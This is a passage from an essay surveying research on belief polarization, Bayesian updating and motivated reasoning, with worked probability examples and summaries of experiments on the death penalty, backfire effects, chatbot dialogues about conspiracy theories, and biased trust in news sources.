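Until they read the methods and criticisms, both groups of students moved in the direction of the evidence. After seeing only the result of the study that found deterrence, supporters reported a change of +1.9 in their belief in deterrence and opponents a change of +0.7. After seeing only the opposite result, supporters reported a change of −0.9 and opponents −1.6.

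Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents 2.8 points higher. Supporters reported a change of +2.8 in their belief in deterrence, and opponents a change of −3.5. The original result was therefore not peculiar to 48 students in the 1970s, and the disagreement is about what the ratings mean.

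### Rating evidence and updating on it

A person can think evidence is poor and still move towards its conclusion. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) imagine a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen of his co-workers and concluded that he is doing a bad job. A thirteenth co-worker then says he is very capable. The supervisor has no reason to think this co-worker less reliable than the others, but she can reasonably conclude that the co-worker is a poor judge or happened to see the employee on a good day.

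In Gerber and Green's model, a belief is a best guess with some uncertainty around it. The weight of a guess or a new observation depends on its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. Suppose the first twelve co-workers rated the employee 3 out of 10 on average, the thirteenth rates him 8, and the supervisor relies only on these ratings and trusts them equally. The thirteenth rating gets one thirteenth of the weight, so her estimate rises from 3 to about 3.4. If a single rating typically misses the truth by 2 points, her new estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.55, and the thirteenth rating is more than eight standard deviations above it. She would call that rating unconvincing even though it changed her mind a little.

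Opponents of the death penalty who call a study unconvincing may still have considered it, and their low opinion of its methods can be reasonable. A surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong, just as a surprising rating lowered the doubter's trust in the fact-checking website. In work that Gerber and Green describe, Jonathan Koehler (1993) found that parapsychologists and their critics both gave lower ratings to studies that disagreed with them about extrasensory perception. He found the same pattern when he led people to form opinions about fictitious scientific issues and then asked them to judge research on those issues. These people had no long-standing loyalty to defend, which makes it less likely that the pattern always depends on one.

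Lord and colleagues largely accepted this. They thought it reasonable to doubt a report of a miraculous cure, and they didn't fault their students for judging the two studies differently. They objected that the students discounted a study because it conflicted with their belief and then treated the remaining evidence as further support for that belief, which seems to use the belief twice.

Readers may also examine the two studies unequally. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Checking a surprising claim more carefully makes sense. But someone who spends ten minutes looking for flaws in one study and one minute on the other will probably find more in the first, even if the studies are equally good. She should allow for the unequal scrutiny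 when she compares them.

### When two Bayesians can move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that it isn't always a mistake to discount a study because of a belief and then hold that belief more strongly. Noor and Yang's theorem shows that mixed evidence can strengthen opposite opinions when people suspect the same source of different faults. Jern and colleagues instead look for cases in which two people agree completely about how the evidence arises.

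They use *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. The two people agree on the arrows and the probabilities attached to them. They can disagree only about variables that have no arrows pointing to them.

If every path from those starting variables to the evidence passes through the hypothesis, the two people must move in the same direction. The simplest case is a single arrow from the hypothesis to the evidence. Both people then use the same likelihood ratio, so the evidence raises both their credences or lowers both. They also can't move toward each other, with the believer becoming less confident and the doubter more confident.

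They can move in opposite directions if some path reaches the evidence without passing through the hypothesis. With one extra variable, three networks allow this:

- The hypothesis and the extra variable each affect the evidence, as the disease and the patient's blood sugar did in the example of the two doctors.
- The extra variable affects both the hypothesis and the evidence, and the hypothesis has no effect of its own on the evidence.
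- The extra variable affects both, and the hypothesis affects the evidence as well.

Jern and colleagues apply the first of these networks to the death penalty. Alice has credence 0.8 that it deters crime, and Bob has 0.2. Each suspects that the experts take the opposite view, so Alice has credence 0.2 that most experts believe in deterrence, and Bob has 0.8. They both assume that nine studies in ten will reach the correct answer if the experts are right, but that only half will if the experts are wrong, because the experts' bias will affect the results.

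| Credence that the death penalty deters crime | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a study that finds no deterrence | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| After a second study that finds deterrence | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Each study moves both Alice and Bob toward its result, but they end up further apart than they started. They diverge because conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are wrong. The probability of these two results in this order is 0.25 if the experts are wrong and 0.09 if they are right. Alice thinks the experts reject deterrence, so evidence that they are wrong strengthens her belief in it. Bob thinks they accept deterrence, so his belief in it weakens.

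Many more pairs of conflicting studies would drive Alice and Bob further apart, with her credence approaching 0.94 and his approaching 0.06. Asking the experts would help more. If they learned that most experts reject deterrence, the two studies would leave Alice at 0.92 and Bob at 0.41, both higher than at the start. *Change My View?* (2026), which discusses similar networks by Freeborn, also concludes that extra evidence can entrench a disagreement and that people may first need to agree on their background assumptions.

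This explanation doesn't fit the Stanford students very well. Lord and colleagues chose students who said that the research supported their views, and who presumably believed it. If Alice and Bob each thought the experts agreed with them, the same two studies would move them closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31.

Jern and colleagues use the second network to offer another explanation, which avoids this problem. Suppose the deterrent effect could be very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong, and people say the death penalty deters crime if the effect is fairly or very strong. Alice's credences in the four strengths are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and Bob's are the same numbers in reverse order. A study reports the true strength with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If one study reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one, Alice's credence in deterrence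 rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Together, the studies lower both people's credence in the two middle strengths. Alice's credence in deterrence rises because three quarters of it was on a very strong effect, while only half of her credence against deterrence was on a very weak one.

Jern and colleagues apply their third network to a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. He gave participants a story in which church leaders covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Among those who accepted the story as true, 11 Christian believers became somewhat firmer in their faith and 8 nonbelievers became more sceptical. In the network, the story is a challenge to Christians' faith, and people with a Christian worldview expect such challenges if Jesus is the son of God. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a believer's credence rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and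 a sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

This one seems contrived. It treats evidence against the Resurrection as only a challenge to people's faith. It also assumes that, on a secular worldview, such challenges would have a probability of just 0.01 if Jesus were the son of God. If that figure were 0.4, the sceptic's credence would rise to about 0.22.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the original experiments can't rule out these explanations, not that any of them is correct. They also generated random probabilities for the three kinds of network and found that two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases, so the effect doesn't require very unusual assumptions. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarize.

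*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that Bayesians with different views can move apart over short runs of evidence, and concludes that the 1979 result can't be considered irrational. This doesn't follow, because a biased reader may give the same answers as a Bayesian, so showing that a Bayesian could have given the students' answers doesn't establish that the students reasoned that way.

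### Conflicting tests for invented diseases

Jern and colleagues then tested whether people polarize when Bayes' rule implies they should. They gave 417 people a diagnosis problem, which let them control the participants' background beliefs. A patient has one of four invented diseases, and the treatment depends only on which of two classes the disease belongs to. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was and said which class they thought more likely. They then saw two conflicting test results and answered again.

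Suppose the two diseases in class A have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, and the two in class B have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. A test indicates the true disease with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1.

| What the two tests indicate | Credence in class A, starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|
| The commoner disease in A and the rarer one in B | 0.82 |
| The rarer disease in A and the commoner one in B | 0.50 |
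| Only the class, with one test for each | 0.65 |

In the first row, the test for the rare disease is probably wrong, so a doctor who already favoured class A should discount it and become more confident in class A. Two doctors who started with opposite charts would disagree more after seeing the same results. The experiment used charts more lopsided than these figures to make the effect stronger.

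The researchers asked some participants which test was more likely to be right before they gave their second answer. In this group, 43% became more confident when Bayes' rule implied they should, compared with 22% when the tests should have cancelled out. Similarly, 63% became less confident when the rule implied they should, compared with 39% when the tests should have cancelled out.

Participants who didn't get the extra question also responded to the chart, but less accurately. When they should have become more confident, the most common response, given by 40%, was to become less confident. People therefore took their background beliefs into account, but many still changed their confidence in the wrong direction. Nobody had a reason to hope for either class of disease, so some people can apparently become more confident after conflicting evidence without wanting a particular answer.

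### Beliefs measured before and after

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, rather than comparing their beliefs before and after reading the studies. A student who opposes the death penalty may answer that question by restating her opposition, even if the studies did not change her view.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared self-reported changes in belief with direct measurements in four studies. Participants again reported that their views on the death penalty had become more extreme, but direct measurements before and after showed no polarization, and the essays they wrote afterwards showed hardly any. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto (1997) found the same difference between reported and measured changes in beliefs about gay people. Gerber and Green mention one exception, a 1995 study by Pomerantz and colleagues that found polarization about the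 death penalty with direct measurements.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarization happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguish people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who move from neutral to moderate. They think the second group is better described as "articulating a position". Counting both groups as polarized makes polarization look more common.

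All the students in 1979 read one study on each side, so even accurate measurements before and after couldn't have shown the effect of either study alone. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people different pairs of studies. Some read two studies that found deterrence, some read two that found none, and others read one of each or a pair that included an inconclusive study. Participants rated their belief in deterrence from 1 to 7 before and after reading. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the published number of participants to 686.

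| Estimated effect of one study on belief in deterrence | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −0.36 | −0.20 |

Both groups shifted their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, and each shifted more when the evidence was against its own side. Supporters' shift after seeing evidence for deterrence is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale. In both groups, replacing two studies that found no deterrence with two that found it would raise belief in deterrence by about one point.

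The same change in evidence would increase support for the death penalty itself by less, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This isn't necessarily a failure to update, because, as Gerber and Green point out, people can agree on the facts and still judge a policy by different standards. Suppose two people learn that executions deter murder and that courts sometimes execute the innocent. Even if they believe both findings equally, one may come to support the death penalty more and the other less.

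Guess and Coppock also ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some participants saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence, some saw graphs in which those states had more, and the rest saw no evidence. The graphs hardly changed participants' views on specific gun policies. However, the evidence against stricter gun laws reduced general support for them by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had been in favour. Neither supporters nor opponents clearly shifted in the opposite direction from the evidence. Because these questions were about policy, the experiment doesn't show how much people changed their minds about whether gun laws reduce violence.

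In another experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of raising it increased opponents' preferred minimum wage by about $0.60, and two videos against raising it lowered supporters' preferred minimum wage by about $1.70. The specific amounts mentioned in the videos may have influenced the dollar answers, but people's general support for a higher minimum wage also moved in the direction the videos argued for.

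Averages like these can hide a few people who moved the other way. Guess and Coppock looked for such people by checking whether opinions became more spread out. The spread didn't clearly grow in the experiments on gun control or the death penalty. It did grow after some of the minimum-wage videos, but that would also happen if everyone moved in the direction of the evidence and some moved much further than others.

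### Corrections that seemed to backfire

The best-known evidence that people become surer of a claim after reading evidence against it comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In experiments published in 2010, they added corrections to mock news articles. Conservatives who read a correction became more confident that Iraq had stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 US invasion, and that tax cuts had increased government revenue. Tappin and Gadsby point out that people often overlook the rest of the results. Nyhan and Reifler did not find the effect for Iraqi weapons in their second experiment, and they did not find it for stem cell research.

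Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire effects on a much larger scale. Tappin and Gadsby report that Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, including abortion, immigration and gun violence, and found no backfire. Guess and Coppock describe 36 tests by Wood and Porter, one of which showed a backfire effect. The effect is rare by either account, which weakens the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument from backfire against Bayesian accounts of belief.

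Other studies have also found backfire effects. In 2013, Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel corrected the myth that a US health care law would create "death panels", and supporters of the politician Sarah Palin came to believe it more if they knew a lot about politics. In other experiments, people's intentions moved the wrong way. For example, correcting myths about vaccines made people who were wary of them less willing to vaccinate. Tappin and Gadsby note that when researchers measure both, beliefs often move towards the evidence even if intentions don't. Similarly, French supporters of Marine Le Pen changed their beliefs about immigration after reading facts that favoured it, but not how they planned to vote.

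Perhaps these experiments rarely found backfire because the topics didn't matter enough to participants. *Confronting Core Issues* tested this by asking people which political issues they cared about most, then using GPT-3, a language model, to write arguments against each person's position. The study found credible evidence of polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

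Hostility doesn't always have this effect. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock 2016) reports 20 survey experiments on political persuasion. In one of them, Coppock added threats and insults to the evidence and found no backfire, and Tappin and Gadsby cite a 2018 replication of that result. The arguments in his experiment weren't tailored to each person's most important issue, which may explain the difference. An insult can also be a reason to distrust a source, so someone who responds badly to it isn't necessarily believing what she wants to believe.

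### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same text, whatever their reasons for disagreeing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instead asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Over three rounds, a chatbot then discussed that evidence with them and argued against the theory. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction remained two months later. People who talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject showed much less change.

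A general correction can fail to address a believer's main reason. For example, someone might think the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly because a third skyscraper collapsed without being hit by a plane. Telling her that official investigations blamed al-Qaeda won't do much to persuade her if she distrusts the government. But if a chatbot explains how fire brought that building down, the collapse no longer seems much more probable on her theory than on the ordinary account. She can then become less confident in the theory without trusting the investigators, though she does have to trust the chatbot to some extent.

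Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it mattered who seemed to be giving the explanation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, they told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that people weren't persuaded only because they thought a machine would be impartial. Participants may have trusted both kinds of source, though, so the result doesn't show that trust is unimportant. A better test would have the same explanation come from someone they consider a liar.

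### How far people should have moved

Two groups may both move towards the evidence and still move too little. Suppose a study has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of deterrence. A supporter who starts at 0.80 should rise to 0.94, and an opponent who starts at 0.20 should rise to 0.50. If both rose by 5 percentage points, they would have moved in parallel but far too little.

Equal movement doesn't prove that two people gave the evidence equal weight, either. If the supporter and the opponent both rose by 14 points, to 0.94 and 0.34, the supporter would have used the full ratio of 4, while the opponent would have used a ratio of only about 2. The comparison is even harder on a seven-point scale of agreement, because nobody knows what probability a 3 or a 5 represents.

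Gerber and Green acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether people have changed their minds enough. Researchers would need to know precisely what each person believed beforehand, what evidence reached her, and how probable she thought that evidence was under each hypothesis. In most of these experiments, researchers never asked the last question. Without this information, they cannot tell whether a small change in belief comes from reasonable doubts about a study or from a wish to disbelieve it.

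An experiment of this kind could also fail to detect that a driver like Ines discounts unwelcome evidence. Suppose she gives the mechanic's report a likelihood ratio of 2, but would have given it 8 if the repair were free. Her credence that her brake pads are worn would rise from 0.30 to 0.46 instead of 0.77. Ruth also moved from 0.30 to 0.46, because she distrusted the mechanic. A researcher who measured only their beliefs before and after would record that both had updated in the correct direction.

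## Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

To tell Ines from Ruth, a researcher has to change what a person wants without changing what she knows. A free repair doesn't quite do this, since it might also change Ruth's opinion of the garage. Political experiments are harder still, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, and those who want a claim to be true usually believe it already and trust the people who assert it.

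### Two explanations for the same result

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) examines this problem in research on American attitudes to climate change. In one experiment it describes, Bolsen and Druckman told people about the scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate. Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans became more convinced, but knowledgeable Republicans didn't change their minds. Perhaps they rejected the message because they didn't want it to be true. They may also have had little confidence in climate scientists, in which case giving the message little weight was consistent with Bayes' rule.

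Studies of what people choose to read also have trouble separating wishes from prior beliefs. Feldman and colleagues found that people who were certain that global warming is happening later used conservative media less. They may have been looking for agreement, or they may have chosen the sources they considered most accurate. Druckman and McGrath conclude that the climate research contains little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning. The difference matters for persuasion, because a more credible messenger may convince someone who distrusts scientists but probably won't convince someone who would reject the claim from anybody.

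They suggest that a person who only wants to be accurate will judge evidence without regard to her prior beliefs about the question. Like Kahan's similar requirement, this rules out reasonable doubts about surprising claims. Researchers therefore need to show more than an effect of prior beliefs on how people judge evidence.

A wish may also have shaped the prior itself, as Little and Nunnari (2025) argue in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, drawing on a formal analysis by Little. Someone who came to believe a claim because she liked it will respond to new evidence just like someone who reached the same credence through good evidence. So if wishes affect only priors, almost no experiment on updating can detect them.

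### Party cues and threats to identity

Researchers have tried several methods of ruling out prior beliefs, and Tappin and Gadsby find problems with all of them. One method is to choose questions on which participants start with similar opinions. But researchers usually measure only each person's best guess, not how sure they are of it, and people who agree on one question may disagree on related questions that affect how they should answer it.

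Peter Ditto used this approach in experiments on how people respond to good and bad medical diagnoses. In his view, bad news makes people think harder, so they consider more explanations and feel less certain that the news is right. On this account, people's wishes affect which results they scrutinize, but needn't distort how they weigh what they find.

Other researchers tell randomly chosen participants that their own party supports a policy, and tell the rest that it opposes the policy. The random assignment shows that the party's position affects opinions, but not why. If a Democrat thinks her party is usually right, its support is evidence that the policy is good, and she should take it into account.

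Experimenters can also randomly assign people to have their identities threatened or affirmed. Tappin and Gadsby consider this promising in principle, but report that recent attempts gave mixed results. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argued that nobody had yet manipulated political motives cleanly.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand gave Americans noisy but informative signals about partisan political questions, measured their beliefs before and after, and compared the results with a politically unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark. The researchers found little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias, as it would if clever people were better at explaining away unwelcome evidence.

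That doesn't rule out a bias that people share regardless of cognitive ability, and the pattern may vary by topic. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found that cognitive ability generally helped people tell true news from false, including when the truth contradicted their positions. On some topics, however, people with higher ability made more motivated judgments. The results suggest that complex topics leave more room for motivated reasoning.

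### Messages that should teach a Bayesian nothing

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem of prior beliefs by fitting each message to the beliefs of the person who received it. The experiment works like this:

1. A participant answers a factual question with a number. For example, the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and she has to guess the figure for 2016. She gives her median, which is the number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.
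2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. True News always tells the truth, and Fake News never does. The source tells her that the answer is greater than her guess, or that it is less, but she doesn't know which source she is hearing from.
3. She says how likely it is that the message came from True News. More accurate answers improve her chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose the message is "greater than". True News sends it if the answer is above her guess, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. She considers each 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her credence that she is hearing from True News shouldn't change. The same is true of "less than".

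This holds whatever she believes about crime. Republican supporters guessed 56 on average and Democratic supporters guessed 50, while the correct answer was 53. But because each message refers to the participant's own guess, people in both parties should find "greater than" and "less than" equally surprising.

A Republican might still prefer to hear "greater than", since it would mean that crime under Obama was worse than she thought. If she trusts the source more when it says this, her prior about crime can't explain why. Conservatism can't explain it either, because a likelihood ratio of 1 has no effect however little weight she gives it. Thaler represents the wish by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

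posterior odds of True News = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for a Bayesian. For a motivated reasoner it is above 1 after a message she likes and below 1 after one she dislikes.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished, 987 passed checks on attention and comprehension. The main analysis covers the 897 who preferred one party to the other, about 70% of them Democratic supporters. There were nine political topics:

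- crime under Obama
- upward mobility
- racial discrimination in hiring
- girls' and boys' grades in maths
- refugees and violent crime
- scientists' views on climate change
- Australia's gun laws
- the politics of journalists
- whether Democrats or Republicans did better in the study

Participants also guessed how well they had done compared with others, and answered neutral questions, such as what the latitude of the centre of the United States is.

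On the political topics, participants thought agreeable messages were 9 percentage points more likely than disagreeable ones to come from True News. Compared with messages on neutral topics, they trusted agreeable messages about 4 points more and disagreeable ones about 5 points less. The gap appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics. It was wider among stronger partisans, and Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rates the two parties almost equally and about 14 for someone who gives one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. Participants also favoured messages saying they had beaten more of their rivals than they thought.

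Participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. Fake News always steers people further in the direction in which they are already wrong. If their wishes had helped cause those errors, its messages would tend to be ones they wanted to hear.

Half of the participants could revise their guess after reading the message. They followed agreeable messages more often than disagreeable ones, but the difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. This suggests that wishes affected their beliefs about the topics mainly through their trust in the source.

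In July 2019 Thaler repeated the experiment with 982 new people who preferred one party to the other. The gap was 7.1 points on political questions worded as before, but only 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Three of the original topics (crime, maths grades and the politics of journalists) no longer showed a clear effect when taken individually. So the bias appears to be real but to depend a good deal on the question.

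### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment depends on each guess being the participant's true median, and a small error would be enough to produce the result. Suppose a participant gives a guess, but with a little more thought she would have credence 0.545 that the answer lies on the side her party would like. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives her credence 0.545 in True News after an agreeable message and 0.455 after a disagreeable one. This 9-point gap would appear even if her wishes had no influence on her beliefs.

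Thaler looked for signs of such errors. The results were much the same for guesses that lay exactly halfway between the participant's upper and lower bounds, so lopsided beliefs don't seem to be responsible. Participants also spent no longer on agreeable messages than on disagreeable ones, so Thaler found no sign that they reconsidered more carefully when they liked the message.

I don't think these checks rule out an error of a few percentage points. Several of the questions included an earlier figure, like the 54 for murders, and people often start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. A Republican who did this would guess lower than she really believed, then reasonably trust a message that said "greater than". But the question about a participant's own performance included no such figure, and the answers showed a similar bias.

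Participants might also have misunderstood what Fake News was. If a Republican took it to mean outlets hostile to Republicans, she would reasonably think a message favourable to her party came from somewhere else. But she would also learn more from agreeable messages than from disagreeable ones she trusted equally, and participants as a group didn't clearly do this. Thaler acknowledges that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants misunderstood it this way.

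In 2018 participants moved their guesses further towards their party after the message, which suggests they weren't expressing party loyalty through answers they didn't believe. Someone doing that would already have slanted her first guess and would have no reason to move it further. In 2019 the tendency was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance, so this evidence is less secure than the main result.

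### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists and psychologists have more often tested for motivated reasoning by giving people news about their own ability. Suppose a student has credence 0.50 that she scored in the top half on an intelligence test. A report that is right 75% of the time should raise her credence to 0.75 if it is positive and lower it to 0.25 if it is negative. If she instead moves to 0.65 after good news and 0.40 after bad news, she updates too little both times, but more after the good news. Averaged over the two equally likely reports, her credence would be 0.525 rather than 0.50, so she also violates the martingale property.

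The results of these experiments conflict. Thaler lists three papers that found larger updates after good news (by Eil and Rao, Möbius and colleagues, and Charness and Dave) and five that didn't (by Ertac, Kuhnen, Coutts, Barron, and Buser and colleagues). Some of them concern money rather than ability. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, notes that some experiments have found stronger responses to bad news.

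This may be partly because people update their beliefs too little after any news. In the example, the student falls short by 10 points after good news and by 15 after bad news, so the effect of her wish is the 5-point difference between two larger errors. Such a small difference is hard to measure when people's answers vary a lot. Thaler's messages avoid this problem because a Bayesian shouldn't change her opinion of the source at all.

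Optimistic updating may also depend on the circumstances. Qiao describes an experiment in which Drobner found that people gave more weight to good news than to bad if they didn't expect to learn the truth soon, but weighed both equally if they did. Believing good news is less attractive if it might soon be contradicted. Hu and Papadokonstantaki found that the asymmetry was strongest when people knew how accurate the feedback was, and absent when its accuracy was ambiguous. This is surprising if ambiguity makes it easier for people to believe what they like.

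Several experiments have asked what people believe about the source of the news, which a test of their final beliefs could miss:

- Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people two signals about their performance on an IQ test. If the signals were identical, they were more likely to have come from the same source, so the second might have added nothing. People generally made too little allowance for this, and made even less when the signals were flattering. The difference disappeared when the signals had nothing to do with their own ability. According to Qiao, there was no significant asymmetry in what people finally believed about their performance.
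- Avtar and Ballyk (2026), whose experiment Qiao also describes, showed people a message about themselves that came from one of two sources. They asked how likely it was that the message came from the more informative one. People's answers shifted in the direction that flattered them, especially when knowing the source mattered more for working out the truth.
- Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020), in *Protecting the Ego*, let people choose how they would receive feedback on their IQ rank. People chose forms of feedback that made bad news less salient, and then updated less when they received it. They didn't update less when the feedback concerned a random number.

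Avtar and Ballyk, like Thaler, ask participants about the source, but their sources differ in how informative they are. That is closer to ordinary life, where people seldom have to choose between someone who always tells the truth and someone who never does. A person can protect her opinion of herself by deciding that criticism came from a poor judge.

Thaler reports that in related work only men systematically leaned towards believing they had performed well, while women were Bayesian on average. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) suggests that men and women are equally susceptible to motivated reasoning and have similar motives about politics, but different motives about their own performance.

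### When nothing is at stake but pleasure or money

Hutmacher and colleagues considered it unsettled whether people distort evidence merely because they would enjoy a different conclusion. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) found no tendency for people to believe the world was in a better state on questions that didn't involve their politics, identity or ego.

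People can still seek out pleasant news. Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, had 158 people enter lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Before each lottery, participants saw five example predictions from each of two "psychics" and chose which one would predict the result. They never saw whether they had won. They strongly preferred the more accurate psychic, but when the two were equally accurate, they tended to choose the one who predicted more wins.

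People who saw more predictions of wins also thought they had won more often, and were more confident about it. But in a second experiment, new participants didn't rate the optimistic psychics as more credible. They seem to have sought out good news because they liked it, without believing its source was better. Ines could similarly end up too optimistic about her brakes by choosing a cheerful mechanic, even if she judged every mechanic's honesty fairly.

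Money lets an experimenter decide which outcome a person wants. Qiao mentions earlier experiments that did this, with mixed results. Mayraz found that randomly assigned stakes shifted beliefs towards the more profitable outcome, but Barron found approximately Bayesian updating and no significant preference for good news.

Qiao's own experiment adds rival explanations of the same evidence. Two carts, A and B, each contain an urn X and an urn Y filled with purple and orange balls. A computer picks X or Y with known probabilities, picks a cart with equal probability, and draws a ball from the chosen urn in that cart. Participants know what each urn contains but see only the colour of the ball. They then say how likely the urn was to be X.

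Suppose urns X and Y start out equally likely. In cart A, purple balls make up 40% of X and 80% of Y. In cart B, they make up 70% of X and 40% of Y. A purple ball is therefore evidence for Y if it came from cart A and for X if it came from cart B. Averaged over the two urns, purple is slightly more common in cart A (60%) than in cart B (55%).

A Bayesian considers both carts and reaches a credence of 0.48 in X. Someone who considers only the cart that best fits the evidence chooses A and reaches 0.33. The table shows what happens if they are paid more when the urn is X, and wishing for X makes them multiply the probability of the evidence under X by some factor.

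| Factor applied to X | Credence in X, using both carts | Credence in X, using the best-fitting cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wish) | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Between 1.3 and 1.4, cart B starts to look like the better fit, and the person who relies on a single cart switches explanations. A very small change in how much she wants X to be true therefore greatly changes what she believes.

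Each participant worked through nine such problems, three times with equal pay for both urns and three times with higher pay for X. Qiao classified participants using only their answers under equal pay. More than 60% took both carts into account, about 17% relied on the best-fitting cart, and the rest were "non-movers".

Higher pay for X raised participants' credence in X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among those who relied on one cart and 0.5 points among those who used both. The theory also predicts a bigger effect when the two carts fit almost equally well, and the results were in that direction but weren't statistically significant. The classification is uncertain because another statistical model put about a third of participants in the best-fit group. The effect was still larger in that group.

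Other experiments suggest single-explanation thinking may be more common than this. Aina and Schneider found it was the most frequent way of updating when people could see what each rival model implied. If it is also common outside the laboratory, a weak wish could have little effect on most people but lead some to adopt a completely different account of the evidence.

### Learning the wish before or after the evidence

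Thaler's messages and Qiao's urns make exact calculations possible, but few people encounter evidence like that. Little and Nunnari used real political information and tested whether the order in which people receive it affects their final beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, the order shouldn't matter, whatever likelihood ratios people use. But if learning her party's position makes someone want a particular conclusion to be true, that wish can affect how she reads an argument only if she learns the position first.

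In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot propositions that had supporters in both parties, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants saw a short argument for or against each one, and the names of two supporters from one party and two opponents from the other. The researchers randomized which party appeared to be in favour and whether the names or the argument came first.

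Participants said they were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for a proposition when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. A favourable argument raised that stated chance by only 5 or 6 points compared with an unfavourable one. Participants also rated arguments that matched their earlier opinions as more persuasive. Researchers have often treated results like these as signs of motivated reasoning, but the endorsements had no more effect when they came before the arguments. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 1 point.

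This null result is fairly precise, but the propositions were chosen so that either party might support them, so few people can have cared deeply about them. The method also can't detect a wish that had already shaped someone's prior.

In the second study, another 1,500 people wrote arguments about three of these propositions and could earn a bonus for being persuasive. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned each person a side to argue, so they also assigned the motive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards.

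People who had to argue for a proposition ended up more favourable to it than people who had to argue against it. The difference was about 7 points when they learned their side after reading and almost 12 points when they knew it from the beginning. About half of the extra 4.7 points seems to have arisen during the reading. There was no clear evidence that people remembered information better when it helped their side, but those who knew their side in advance were especially likely to use such information in their arguments.

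The order in which people receive information can matter even when they have no wish about the conclusion, as it did when Hey and colleagues told readers about a source's credibility before or after its message. Someone preparing an argument also has a practical reason to look for points on her own side. She errs when she later forgets that she was looking for them and treats what she found as a fair sample. Still, the two studies together suggest that having to argue for a position biases people more than learning where their party stands.

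### How large the effect of wishes appears to be

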